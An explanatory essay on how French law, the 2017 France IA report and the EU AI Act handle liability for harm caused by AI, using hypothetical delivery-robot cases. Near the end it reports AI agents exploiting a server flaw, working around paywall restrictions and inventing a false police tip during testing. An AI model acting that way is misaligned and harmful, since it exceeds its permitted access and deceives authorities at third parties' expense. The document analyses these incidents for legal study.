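# Alexandra Bensamoun and Grégoire Loiseau on managing AI risks: from ethics to civil liability

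## The two authors, their 2017 articles and the French law they start from

Alexandra Bensamoun and Grégoire Loiseau are French professors of private law, the body of law that governs dealings between people and companies. In 2017 they wrote together about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), including who should compensate the victim when an AI system causes harm. Much of the public debate at the time was about ethics, meaning charters and codes of conduct for the people who build such systems. The two professors took the more traditional view that existing civil law can deal with disputes over such harm, with special rules for a few machines such as self-driving cars. The relevant part of that law is civil liability, the duty to compensate a person for harm, as distinct from criminal punishment.

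Courtois, Bensamoun and colleagues (2017) give the fullest open statement of this answer in *Intelligence artificielle*, a March 2017 report for France's national AI strategy. They concluded that AI had left no legal void in the French rules on liability. Bensamoun and Loiseau signed the report with ten other people, so it is better evidence of what the two professors were willing to endorse than of what either would have written alone.

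### Two professors and what they wrote

Bensamoun worked on copyright law before she turned to AI. According to Université Paris-Saclay's *Alexandra Bensamoun* (2025), a profile of her career, she wrote her thesis on the dialogue between legislators and judges in copyright law, became a lecturer at Université Paris-Sud in 2007 and ran a research centre on intellectual property there from 2013 to 2016. She then took a chair at Rennes, which she held when the 2017 articles appeared. Ministers have consulted her often since. She sat on the interministerial commission that gave the French president its report on AI in March 2024, and that December she gave the culture minister a report on implementing the EU's AI Regulation. She told the university that it makes no sense to set innovation against regulation.

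Loiseau, who in 2017 was a professor at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, works on the law of persons, which determines who or what can hold rights, including newborn children and limited companies. In November 2014 he and Matthieu Bourgeois published "Du robot en droit à un droit des robots" ("From the robot in law to a law of robots") in *La Semaine Juridique*, a weekly law journal. There was still little writing on the subject. *Le moment est venu de reconnaître un statut juridique aux robots*, by two Swiss lawyers, Métille and Guyot (2015), listed five items of further reading, including Loiseau and Bourgeois's article and Isaac Asimov's robot stories.

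A machine that appears to decide for itself is awkward for both specialities. French copyright law protects works that bear the mark of a human author, and the law of persons separates persons from things.

Bensamoun and Loiseau published joint work in two journals in 2017. "La gestion des risques de l'intelligence artificielle. De l'éthique à la responsabilité" ("Managing the risks of artificial intelligence: from ethics to liability") appeared in the general edition of *La Semaine Juridique*, cited as JCP G. In *Dalloz IP/IT*, a journal of intellectual property and digital law, they wrote on integrating AI into the legal order, both in ordinary law (the general rules of French civil law, which apply where no special rule does) and in special branches of law. Courtois and colleagues cited a joint article on this subject as forthcoming, under a title ending in "questions de temps" ("questions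 of time"). The citation is in a footnote that supports a remark about American copyright registration and a photograph that a monkey took of itself, and does not concern liability.

Both journals keep their articles behind a paywall. The title of the JCP G article refers to a move from ethics to liability, but it doesn't show how the two authors argued for that move or how far they took it. Readers without a subscription have to rely on the March 2017 report for the reasoning.

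The book came later and is also a collective work. *Droit de l'intelligence artificielle* was first published in 2019 and is now in its third edition (Bensamoun and Loiseau, 2026). Its 593 pages are by academics who each cover their own speciality. The topics include ethics, the law of persons, liability and insurance, self-driving vehicles, contracts, criminal law, health, banking and military law, according to the publisher's summary. Université Paris-Saclay describes the pair as co-authors, but the library record lists them as editors, so the views in each chapter belong to whoever wrote it.

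### The occasion: Strasbourg in February, Paris in March

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. The resolution formally asked the European Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation, to do so, but did not itself change the law. The Paris lawyer Soulez (2018) recounted in *Questions juridiques au sujet de l'intelligence artificielle* that members of the Parliament thought the matter urgent and wanted ethical standards, clearer legal rules, and an answer to whether robots fit the existing legal categories or need a new one. The resolution came with a code of ethical conduct for robotics engineers and raised the possibility of giving some robots legal personality.

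The request responded to a gap that the Parliament's legal affairs committee saw in existing liability rules. In a report of 27 January 2017, which Soulez quotes, the committee held that these rules cover a robot's act only if someone can trace it to a particular human being, such as the maker or the user, and that person could have foreseen and avoided the harm. If the committee was right, more victims will go without compensation as machines behave more independently.

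On 20 January 2017 the French government launched France IA, a set of working groups that were to prepare a national strategy, with one group on legal questions. On 15 March, de Ganay and Gillot (2017) submitted *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, a report on AI for the French Parliament's office for science and technology assessment.

Georgie Courtois, a partner in a Paris law firm, led the legal group, and Bensamoun was co-lead. The group held all its hearings between 1 and 13 March and dated its report the same month. The eighteen-page report covers the protection of algorithms, transparency, data, liability and works created with AI. Liability takes up between two and three pages. According to a note on the contents page, the opinions in the report bind the signatories and not the government.

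Of the report's twelve signatories, three were academics (Bensamoun, Loiseau and Danièle Bourcier of the national research centre CNRS) and four came from law firms, one of them a trainee. The other five worked for companies or professional associations, among them the IT group Atos, the robot maker SoftBank Robotics and two digital industry trade bodies. The group heard from Microsoft, Yseop, IBM, SAP and Google, and took written contributions from Intel and two smaller technology firms. The report lists no consumer group, victims' association or insurer, although Courtois and colleagues expected insurers' choices to decide where the cover for AI risks would attach. The group's repeated concern about holding back innovation is what one would expect given who took part, and a reader should not take it as a finding, though this does not make the legal analysis wrong.

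The signatories did not all think alike either. Marie Soulez, one of the twelve, wrote on her own a year later that the group had concluded that combining existing legal regimes with flexible contracts would give enough legal certainty in all but special cases. Further down the same page, she called the classic liability regimes ill-suited to AI. She may have changed her mind or signed a compromise. We therefore can't assume that a sentence in the March 2017 report states the view of any one signatory, including Bensamoun and Loiseau.

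### Three routes to compensation in French law

The claim that there is "no legal void" refers to particular rules, most of them in the Civil Code. A reform that took effect in October 2016 renumbered this part of the Code, so the famous article 1382 became article 1240, and older books and judgments use the old numbers. The rules below are for victims who have no contract with the person they sue. Victims who do have one must normally sue on the contract, though both kinds of victim can rely on product liability. Road accidents involving motor vehicles have had their own statute since 1985.

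The first route is fault. Under article 1240, a person whose fault harms someone else must repair that harm, and under article 1241 carelessness is enough. The victim sues the person or company at fault and must prove the fault, the harm and the causal link. Judges ask whether the defendant behaved as a reasonable person would have in the same situation. Suppose a jogger looks back over her shoulder, runs into a pensioner at a bus stop and breaks his hip. He wins because he can show what she did wrong. The rule is much harder to use against the makers of a complicated machine, because the victim must find out who did what and then persuade a court that a careful engineer would have acted differently.

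Liability for things does not require that inquiry. Under the first paragraph of article 1242, a person is liable for harm caused by the things in his keeping. For most of the nineteenth century, lawyers read this paragraph as only an introduction to the narrower rules on animals and collapsing buildings that follow. Industrial accidents changed that, because injured workers and their families often could not prove that anyone was at fault. In 1896 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, relied on the paragraph after a boiler explosion killed a mechanic on a tugboat. On 13 February 1930, in the case of a girl run down by a lorry, its full bench settled that a keeper cannot avoid liability by proving that he did nothing wrong.

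That left open who the keeper is. A thief took a doctor's car and killed a postman with it, and the postman's family sued the doctor. On 2 December 1941 the full bench held that the keeper is the person who has the use, direction and control of the thing. The doctor had lost all three to the thief, so he was not liable under this rule. Both rulings still apply. Pouget (2019) cites them as authorities in *La réparation du dommage impliquant une intelligence artificielle*, a doctoral thesis on compensation for harm involving AI.

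So the victim must prove the harm, show that the thing played an active part in causing it, and sue its keeper. If the thing was moving and struck her, courts presume the active part. If it was standing still, she must show that its position or condition was abnormal. Courts also presume that the owner is the keeper, unless the owner shows that control had passed to someone else. For example, if a self-employed decorator's ladder topples and breaks a passer-by's wrist, she need not show that he set it up badly. He can avoid liability entirely only by showing that the accident was caused by an outside event that nobody could have foreseen or resisted, and an ordinary gust of wind would not qualify. If she was careless herself, the court may reduce what he owes her.

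The European Parliament committee's diagnosis looks doubtful because French courts stopped asking in 1930 whether the keeper could have foreseen and avoided the particular accident. It is still unclear whether anybody has "direction and control" of a machine that acts on its own, but that is a narrower problem.

The third route, product liability, is newer and comes from a European directive of 25 July 1985, which made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. France did not transpose it until 1998, and the rules are now in articles 1245 and following. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people may legitimately expect of it. The victim must prove the harm, the defect and the causal link between the two. The defendant is the producer, a term that covers the maker of the finished product or of a component, a firm that puts its own brand on the goods and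 whoever imports them into the EU. If the handle of a new kettle snaps off and the boiling water scalds a guest, the guest can sue the manufacturer even though she bought nothing from it. She has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. Her claim expires ten years after the manufacturer put that kettle on the market, unless she has already gone to court.

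Producers have defences that keepers lack. A producer is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. It can also plead the development-risk defence by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at that time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Both defences were written for products such as kettles and medicines, and they could matter much more for software that goes on learning after its sale. A directive adopted in 2024, which expressly covers software, replaces the 1985 directive for products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

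A victim cannot always choose the legal basis for her claim. She may still sue a producer for a fault distinct from the defect. But the Cour de cassation has held since 2018 that she may not sue the producer as keeper of a product it has already put on the market, because such a claim concerns a lack of safety and must be brought under product liability, with its deadlines and defences. Much therefore depends on whether an accident is attributed to the producer or the keeper. Courtois and colleagues proposed dividing AI accidents this way, with the manufacturer bearing the risks of design and the owner or user the risks of use.

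## Why ethics charters are not enough, and what should bind developers

All three routes to compensation begin after harm has happened. Much of the 2017 debate was about an earlier stage, when engineers design and test a system. Most proposals for that stage were soft law, meaning charters, codes of conduct and guidelines that are not legally binding. By 2020, European institutions had still written only soft law specifically for AI, according to Pouzet's master's thesis, *Les modes de régulation de l'intelligence artificielle par le droit européen* (2020).

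### The ethics codes of 2017

The European Parliament annexed a "Charter on Robotics" to its resolution of February 2017. The charter contained a code of ethical conduct for engineers, a code for the committees that review research, and model licences for designers and users. Engineers were to act in people's interests, do no harm, protect privacy and build robots whose actions a user can undo. The designers' licence called for an obvious way to switch the machine off, and the users' licence prohibited turning a robot into a weapon. The engineers' code was voluntary, and its drafters wrote that it should complement legislation, not replace it. Libération's *Accusé BXV 2000, levez-vous!* (2017), however, described an ethical framework, recommended by Mady Delvaux, the MEP behind the resolution, that would be binding on scientists in their research.

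In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had already founded the Partnership on AI to agree on good practices. Courtois and colleagues cited it, together with Elon Musk's founding of OpenAI, as a sign that companies had grasped the commercial value of trust, at a time when trust was low among French users. Three of the five founders also gave evidence to the group.

Academics contributed lists of principles. Nicholas Diakopoulos and Sorelle Friedler, of the research institute Data & Society, proposed responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. In the March 2017 report, fairness appears as *justiciabilité*, a French word for whether someone can take a matter to court, which no list of principles can entitle a person to do.

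### The case for soft law, and its limits

Legislators are slow, and they know less about AI systems than the companies that build them. France's broadcasting regulator, the CSA, thought that any attempt to regulate algorithms would probably fail, because the technology keeps changing and companies keep the details secret. Courtois and colleagues quoted the remark with approval, and later events partly support it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later. Legislators then had to write a new chapter for the models behind such products before adopting the Act in 2024, whereas the signatories of a charter could have revised it in weeks.

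People also follow soft law more than one might expect, given that nobody can punish them for ignoring it. Pouzet cites the jurist Alexandre Flückiger, who attributes this partly to bluff, since people give a text that looks like a statute some of the obedience they would give a real one.

For a civil lawyer, though, a charter may be most valuable because a court can use it. After the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999, the French courts found the oil group Total at fault because it had carelessly applied its own voluntary procedure for inspecting ships before using them. A judge could treat an AI company's published testing policy in the same way. Under consumer law, a company that advertises its adherence to a code and then breaks a firm commitment in it may also be misleading its customers.

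These arguments work only against a company that has made promises. In an example from *IA, Erreur et Droit* (Poullet, 2020), a conference paper on liability for AI, a programming error causes a care robot to push an elderly person down the stairs. Even if the manufacturer had signed every charter of 2017, none of them would entitle the victim to compensation. She would have to sue under civil law, with the charters as evidence at most. If the manufacturer had signed nothing, she would not have even that evidence, and careless companies have the most reason not to sign.

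Lawsuits also leave gaps, because some harms may never reach a court. Poullet points to software that excludes groups of people from housing, or charges them more, based on criteria generated by the software itself. The people affected can't foresee those criteria and may not know that they have anything in common, so they struggle to defend themselves together. This is a reason to want rules that apply at the design stage and bind everyone.

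### Where the 2017 position stood

The JCP G article is behind a paywall, so the nearest open evidence of how Bensamoun and Loiseau saw soft law is again the March 2017 report. Pouzet also quotes a sentence from the first edition of the book on AI law they edited, which describes soft law as "the most natural" legal form for ethical principles. She cites the book as a whole and names no chapter author, so the sentence may not be theirs.

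Neither text rejects soft law. One of the report's six formal recommendations was for France to encourage AI companies to agree on reference principles, such as guides, good practices and a transparency standard. Courtois and colleagues reported a rough consensus that users should know where a system's data come from and what the system is for. They did not want this openness to expose valuable algorithms to competitors.

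Bensamoun and Loiseau also gave contracts a large role. An AI service may involve a platform, a data supplier and a company that writes the algorithm, and the technology keeps changing after the sale. A contract lets these businesses settle who does what, and they can amend it as the system develops. Bensamoun and Loiseau accepted that the weaker party needs protection from abuse, and suggested that someone monitor the clauses in use and identify the good ones.

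Like a charter, a contract can't impose duties on a company that hasn't agreed to it. The injured care-home resident has no contract with the company that wrote the robot's software.

### A developer who is hard to sue, and systems that may fail

Courtois and colleagues pointed out two problems that a compensation system might not solve. One was an imbalance between the company that makes a robot and the company that develops the AI inside it. The robot maker usually doesn't own the software, but hardware and software together form one complex product, so a victim can hold the maker liable fairly easily. Holding the developer liable is harder, because developers' contracts describe the AI as a mere tool that learns from the customer's use of it. The customer then appears to share in the machine's decisions.

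The group learned this from its hearings. The finding is awkward for a report that recommends contracts, because contracts help distance the developer from the accident.

The developers' argument has some merit. Soulez gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter to learn from conversations with the public. Within hours it was posting racist remarks. She asks whether the designer, the user, the owner or the chatbot was responsible. Users did contribute to what Tay posted, but Microsoft chose to let strangers train it in public, and a contract that calls the product a tool would not change that.

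The other problem was dependence. Courtois and colleagues feared "captivity", in which whole activities can't function without AI applications, and asked what anyone could do if the AI stopped working or began to work badly. They called this a systemic risk because the harm could spread beyond one sector and weaken national control over digital infrastructure. Damages are a poor remedy here, since a hospital whose scheduling system goes down needs it back that afternoon and might wait three years for a court award.

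### The duties proposed for developers

Courtois and colleagues feared that a further liability regime for developers would hold the industry back, so they suggested obligations instead, starting with transparency. Developers would explain how they tested each version of a system, what the tests found, and the goal of any predictive algorithm. A bank that buys credit-scoring software would then know whether it predicts who will repay or who will be profitable. A victim could also use the test records to show what the developer knew, which would help with the imbalance between them.

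To protect people and institutions that depend on an AI system, an independent authority would decide when the service had to keep running. This would perhaps be the European robotics and AI agency that the Parliament had requested. A supplier could not then switch off a system that a hospital needed.

The duty of neutrality was aimed mainly at discrimination, and would cover the data behind a system, its tests and its processing. For example, recruitment software that learns from a company's past hires, nearly all of them men, may mark women down. The signatories also proposed separating AI systems so that a bias in one would not spread to others. They gave this a single line and no example, but it might mean that a credit-scoring system should not learn from a fraud detector's output. Lastly, people would have a right to object to algorithmic processing or to contest a resulting decision.

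These proposals were ideas for discussion rather than a draft law, and their legal force is unclear. The signatories wrote that obligations "could be imposed" on developers "in the form of principles", and they specified no penalties. The formal recommendations at the end of the report omit the proposals, except for the voluntary work on transparency.

### What the AI Act made binding

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or score borrowers. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. According to Alain Bensoussan Avocats' *Reglement europeen intelligence artificielle* (2024), the Act defines these as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own systems.

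The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with extra time for older models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach them. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027. The same deal moved the date for AI built into products such as toys and lifts from August 2027 to August 2028. On that timetable, the high-risk duties are law but do not yet apply in late 2026.

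Transparency about tests and purpose has fared best of the 2017 proposals. The developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, with an exemption for most open-source models. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. For high-risk systems, the developer will need a technical file that states the system's intended purpose and includes signed and dated test reports. Regulators can demand these documents, but the Act gives an injured person no general right to see them. It is also uncertain how much these duties help. Vuarin and Steyer, in *L'injonction à la transparence*, call transparency a double-edged tool for organisations and question whether it helps them manage risk.

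Neutrality became a duty to take care over data. Developers of high-risk systems will have to use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, look for biases and take steps to correct them. French lawyers would call this an obligation of means rather than an obligation of result, because the developer must make a proper effort but does not guarantee that the system will treat everyone fairly.

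The right to contest a decision comes more from the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, adopted in 2016 and in application since May 2018. In principle, it forbids significant decisions about a person by automated means alone. Where a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, the person can still demand human review and contest the result. Poullet adds that the reviewer needs the technical skill and the authority to overrule the machine, since people find it hard to doubt a computer's output. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributed to a significant decision, even if a human made the final choice. That right depends on the high-risk classification, so it is doubtful that anyone can use it before the postponed rules apply.

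Continuity of service did not become a general duty. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand errors and faults, but it doesn't oblige a supplier to keep a service running. In the Act, "systemic risk" instead means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must assess and reduce that risk. The closest rule to the 2017 idea is in financial law. Since January 2025, the EU has required banks and insurers to plan for the loss of a critical technology supplier, which puts the burden on the customer rather than the developer.

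Separation of AI systems did not become law either, and the market has moved away from it. Thousands of products may now run on the same general-purpose model, so a bias in that model can appear in all of them. The Act allows this and tries to manage the risk through documentation and testing. Its rule on feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased output, applies only within a single high-risk system.

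The AI Act did more to address the imbalance between robot maker and developer, at least in their duties. Poullet had criticised the GDPR for placing obligations only on those who control or process personal data, when many others help to build an AI system. A company that sells software and never handles its customers' data can escape the GDPR altogether. The AI Act applies to developers as such, and a contract that calls the product a tool does not release them from their duties.

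Soft law still has a place in this system. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that shows developers of general-purpose models how to meet their duties. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused. A charter of the 2017 kind would not have bound Meta after that refusal, but the Act still does. By not signing, Meta gave up only one convenient way to show that it complies.

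Fines under the Act go to public funds, and the Act itself gives victims no right to damages. The care-home resident still has to bring a civil claim to get her medical bills paid, though proof that the developer had skipped a test required by law would help her case.

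## How existing liability rules would deal with harm caused by AI

The care-home resident's lawyer has to decide which of the three routes to take and whom to sue. Courtois and colleagues dealt with both questions in about a page of the March 2017 report. They said there was "no legal void", meaning that judges could, for the time being, use existing liability rules to settle the disputes likely to arise.

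The group's claim that there is no legal void means only that courts have a rule to apply. It could be true even if existing law left many victims without compensation, because a court that dismisses a claim on the ground that the producer has a good defence is still applying a rule. The group wanted the special rules for self-driving cars in place before the cars came onto the market. Vial (2022), in *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle et responsabilité civile*, rejects even this limited claim and holds that neither ordinary liability nor product liability can apply to AI.

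### Structure risk and behaviour risk

The group wanted the kind of risk behind an accident to determine which liability rules apply. Structure risk comes from an intelligent object's design, and the manufacturer would answer for it under product liability. Behaviour risk comes from the object's use, and the owner or user would answer for it under liability for things. The victim could sue the manufacturer, owner, user and AI developer together without first working out which kind of risk caused the accident. The defendants could then rely on their contracts to divide the compensation owed.

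Berthold Goldman proposed this distinction in his 1946 doctoral thesis, for accidents in which the person holding an object had no power over what was wrong inside it. The Cour de cassation took up the idea on 5 January 1956, in a case about a cylinder of compressed oxygen that exploded during delivery. A haulier decides how to carry a cylinder but can't inspect the inside of it. The court overturned a judgment that treated the haulier as keeper, because the appeal judges had not asked whether he could supervise and control every part of the cylinder.

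According to *La responsabilité du fait des choses*, a University of Orléans law course, courts split the keeper's role in this way only for products with a force of their own and a hidden defect, such as gas bottles and televisions that imploded. The split let injured owners claim from the manufacturer. Otherwise, as the presumed keepers, they would have had no one to sue. According to the course, this case law ended in April 2002, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the relation between product liability and other no-fault regimes. Since then, victims have not been able to choose between the two.

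Courtois and colleagues kept the old terms but moved structure risk to product liability. Their version complies with the 2002 ruling but puts the victim at some disadvantage, because the victim then faces the development-risk defence.

Other lawyers have since used the same two words differently, including Métais (2024) in *Vers une responsabilité civile « présumée » ?*, a short article published online by the legal think tank Le Club des juristes. The Paris Court of Appeal's *Comment réparer les préjudices économiques résultant de l'usage d'un système d'IA ?* (2025), a guidance sheet for judges and lawyers, uses them in another way.

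| Version | Who answers for structure | Who answers for behaviour | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| French courts before 2002 | Manufacturer | Owner or user | Liability for things |
| Courtois and colleagues | Manufacturer | Owner or user | Product liability for structure, liability for things for behaviour |
| Métais | Hardware manufacturer | Software developer | Liability for things |
| Paris Court of Appeal | AI provider | Professional user | Liability for things |

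The differences affect who pays. If an algorithm mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, Courtois and colleagues would call this a design problem and hold the manufacturer liable. Métais describes a split in which the algorithm counts as the machine's behaviour, so the software developer would be liable.

The Paris version is hard to reconcile with the rule that a victim may not sue a producer as keeper of a product already on the market. It may still help businesses, since the Paris Court of Appeal notes that only private individuals will be able to use the reformed product liability rules. For example, a haulier that lost a month's bookings because a port's scheduling software broke down, and had no product liability claim, could try suing the software provider as keeper of the structure.

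### A delivery robot and a bill for €100,000

Suppose a grocer in Lyon owns a delivery robot that travels at walking pace. One company built the robot and bought its detection software from another. The robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her knee, and her medical costs, lost earnings and pain come to €100,000. The robot went on sale before 9 December 2026, so the older product liability rules apply. We also assume that a court would not class the robot as a motor vehicle. If it did, the 1985 statute on road accidents would replace the ordinary claim against the robot's keeper.

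**Faulty detection software.** The software doesn't recognise people carrying umbrellas. The pedestrian sues the robot maker under product liability. She can also sue the software developer, because French law makes the producer of a defective component and the company that built it into the product jointly liable, each for the full amount. She must prove her injury, the defect and the link between them, but she doesn't have to find the error in the code. A robot that doesn't stop for someone with an umbrella lacks the safety people may expect. The maker can't argue that the defect appeared later, since the robot left the factory with the same software. The development-risk defence also fails if a test in the rain would have revealed the problem.

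The pedestrian collects the €100,000 from the maker. The software contract caps the developer's contribution at €20,000, so the maker must pay the other €80,000 for the developer's mistake unless a court sets the cap aside, for instance because the developer was grossly negligent. The cap doesn't bind the pedestrian, so if the maker were bankrupt, she could collect all €100,000 from the developer.

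The victim might prefer to sue the grocer, who is local and probably insured. The 2017 allocation doesn't place this loss on him, but as Pouget points out, a keeper can't escape liability by blaming a defect in the thing itself. The grocer would have to pay the victim and then claim the money back from the producer. The 2017 allocation is therefore a better guide to who should finally bear the loss than to whom the victim may sue.

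Suppose a grocer's robot has working software, but an assistant carelessly stacks crates in front of its camera and sends it through a crowded market, where it hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian can sue the grocer as the robot's keeper, since an employer remains the keeper of equipment that employees use in their work. She must prove her injury and show that the robot was moving when it hit her.

If the woman had stepped backwards into the robot's path while filming the market, the court might reduce her award by a fifth, to €80,000. Otherwise the grocer owes her the full €100,000 and has no claim against the maker, because the robot was safe when used properly. But a missing warning can make a product defective, so if the manual never told buyers to keep the camera clear, both businesses would be liable to her. The court might then have the grocer bear €70,000 and the maker €30,000, unless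 their contract divided the damages differently.

Over six months of use after the sale, the robot learns, without anyone teaching it, that pedestrians jump aside if it doesn't slow down and that its deliveries then arrive sooner. The habit of not slowing down is hard to classify as structure risk or behaviour risk, because it comes from both the robot's design and the streets where the grocer used it.

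The pedestrian would argue in her claim against the maker that a robot able to unlearn caution was already defective when it went on sale. The maker would reply that the dangerous habit did not exist then, or that nobody could have discovered that it would develop. Either side might win. Her claim against the grocer is more likely to succeed, because the robot was moving when it hit her and its own learning is not an outside event that would excuse the grocer as its keeper.

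The grocer pays €100,000 and tries to recover it from the maker. However, the sales contract describes the robot as a tool that learns from its customer, and it makes the buyer responsible for what the robot learns. If that clause is enforceable, the grocer bears the whole loss caused by a habit he didn't want the robot to learn and may not have noticed. If the contract had split such losses equally, each of them would have paid €50,000, but a small shop that buys on standard terms is unlikely to get such a contract.

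Courtois and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They thought experience might show a need to adapt some details of the rules, such as the development-risk defence. Métais made a similar criticism seven years later, because an AI system can develop unforeseen behaviour after it goes into service.

### Who controls a machine that keeps learning?

The grocer can best argue that he was never the machine's keeper, because nobody can direct and control a machine that decides for itself. Pouget answers by reinterpreting the old test of use, direction and control. On this reading, a person uses a learning machine by benefiting from its services, and directs it by giving it instructions or training it. Control means managing the resulting risks, and being able to switch the machine off is often enough.

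The Cour de cassation is unlikely to decide that a business isn't the keeper of its robot just because the business doesn't understand it. In 1984 the court held that a child of only three was the keeper of a stick that had put out another child's eye.

Some case law supports the grocer. A person becomes the new keeper of a thing only if he received the means to prevent the harm it might cause, and Pouget cites a 2006 decision in which the thing's complexity prevented a transfer. If the maker still updates the robot remotely, the grocer could argue that control never passed to him. If he wins, the pedestrian can't sue the maker as keeper either, and the maker may have a good defence under product liability. She could receive no compensation, although nobody disputes that the robot broke her knee. This is the closest the scheme comes to a real void, and it gives judges a strong reason to reject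 the grocer's argument.

The case for treating the owner as a care robot's keeper is weaker when the owner depends on the robot for care. Pouget quotes the law professor Alexandra Mendoza-Caminade, who says that the better a care robot adapts to a frail person's weaknesses, the harder it is to justify holding that person liable. Pouget replies that civil liability exists to compensate victims, so the owner's frailty shouldn't matter. This approach protects a visitor whom the robot knocks over, but it is hard on the owner unless insurance covers the damages.

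Strangers may also have influenced the machine. If teenagers train the delivery robot to chase people, the grocer and the teenagers would normally each owe the victim the full amount. The grocer avoids liability only if the interference was an outside event that he could neither foresee nor resist. The same test applies to hacking. The Cour de cassation described computer viruses as a known risk as early as 1997, so it is hard to argue that an attack was unforeseeable. Pouget would still excuse a keeper who had taken proper precautions, because courts can accept a storm as an excuse even though storms are a known risk.

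### Proving that an algorithm went wrong

Métais writes that liability for things poses a further obstacle, because judges require the thing to be abnormal and this is hard to show for a complex algorithm. This overstates the difficulty for a moving delivery robot, since courts presume that it played an active part in causing the harm. A victim who trips over the robot while it is parked does have to show abnormality, but a photograph of it blocking the pavement might be enough.

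Proof is harder when the injured woman has to show that the robot was defective. One accident isn't enough, because even a reasonably safe robot may occasionally hit somebody. She can ask a judge to appoint an expert before the trial. If the expert sends the robot towards a dummy with an umbrella fifty times and it fails to stop nine times, while comparable robots always stop, she has good evidence of a defect without knowing how the software works.

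In its guidance, the Paris Court of Appeal recommends this kind of indirect proof. The Civil Code allows judges to infer a fact from clues that are serious, precise and consistent with each other, and the court suggests they could do so where an AI system's complexity hides the causal link. It adds that a breach of the AI Act can count as fault. The guidance doesn't bind judges, and the court acknowledged in June 2025 that there was no settled case law.

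Better records would help too. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution proposed a "black box" for every robot, to store data on each operation and the logic behind its decisions. The data could show whether the camera detected the pedestrian and when the robot braked. But if the system learned from millions of examples, the data may still not explain why the robot didn't brake earlier.

### Software without a body

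Courtois and colleagues applied their reasoning to robots and to AI with no physical form, but did not explain why such software counts as a "thing". The Civil Code doesn't limit the word to physical objects. Pouget relies on this and on a 1991 judgment in which a Paris court accepted liability for a television image. That judgment is a weak basis for a rule about all software. A 2017 draft reform of civil liability would have limited liability for things to physical ones, and some commentators regard liability for anything else as mostly theoretical, because the victim can usually sue the person behind it for fault.

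Métais notes that the split he describes doesn't cover AI without a body. This weakness is specific to his version, which requires a hardware manufacturer. The 2017 version can cover a chatbot because it requires only a designer and a user.

A keeper's liability for harm caused by a thing also may not help when the user is the victim. Suppose a symptom-checking app tells a man with chest pains to rest, and he has a heart attack. If he is the app's keeper, he can't sue himself, just as the owner of the imploding television couldn't. He would have to show a defect in the app or rely on his contract with the company that runs it.

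### A test on software agents

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for example on websites, make these difficulties more pressing. Neither Courtois and colleagues nor the Paris Court of Appeal discussed agents, so applying the French rules to them is an extrapolation.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several cases in which its Claude models acted improperly on real websites. Some exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and some worked around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

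In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came across a page about the murder and told the police it had seen someone who matched the description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

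Suppose a French company had run the same test, and the police had followed up the tip by searching a shop. Rumours spread, and the shopkeeper loses €100,000 in trade. Product liability would not compensate him, because it covers injury and damage to property but not lost trade alone. It also applies only to products that have been put on the market, and a company testing its own model hasn't done that.

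Under liability for things, the claimant would have to persuade the court that software is a thing. The other conditions would be easier to meet. The company looks like the keeper because it set the task, gave the agent access to the web and could have stopped it. A false witness report is also plainly abnormal, however the model produced it.

Fault is probably his best basis for a claim. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A French judge could find it careless to let an agent use live websites with that gap in its instructions, particularly now that other companies can read what happened.

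In this example, one company both designed and used the agent, so the shopkeeper has only one company to sue. If a customer had been running it, the developer would blame the customer's incomplete instructions and call the problem behaviour risk. The customer would say that a model shouldn't invent evidence whatever its instructions, and call the problem structure risk. Both arguments are reasonable, so the shopkeeper would do best to sue both companies.

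Before he could sue, he would have to find out that an AI agent had sent the tip and which company was behind the agent. In Philadelphia, it took about two months for anyone to detect the false tip and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

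## Legal personality, a special AI regime, or waiting

French lawyers disagree about whether problems like these call for new law. Alain Bensoussan, a longtime Paris technology lawyer, would make the robot liable. Alexandre Vial would create a separate liability regime for AI. Courtois and colleagues, including Bensamoun and Loiseau, preferred to wait until accidents, judgments and insurance policies had shown which rules needed changing.

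### Bensoussan's case for the robot as a person

Humans and companies have legal personality, the capacity to hold rights, duties and assets in their own name. The European Parliament suggested in its 2017 resolution that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might one day have it too, as "electronic persons" who must make good the harm they cause. Bensoussan had been arguing for something similar since 2013, as he recalls in *Réflexions sur la personne robot*, a column in the magazine Planète Robots. Marie Soulez, who worked at his firm, signed the March 2017 report against the idea.

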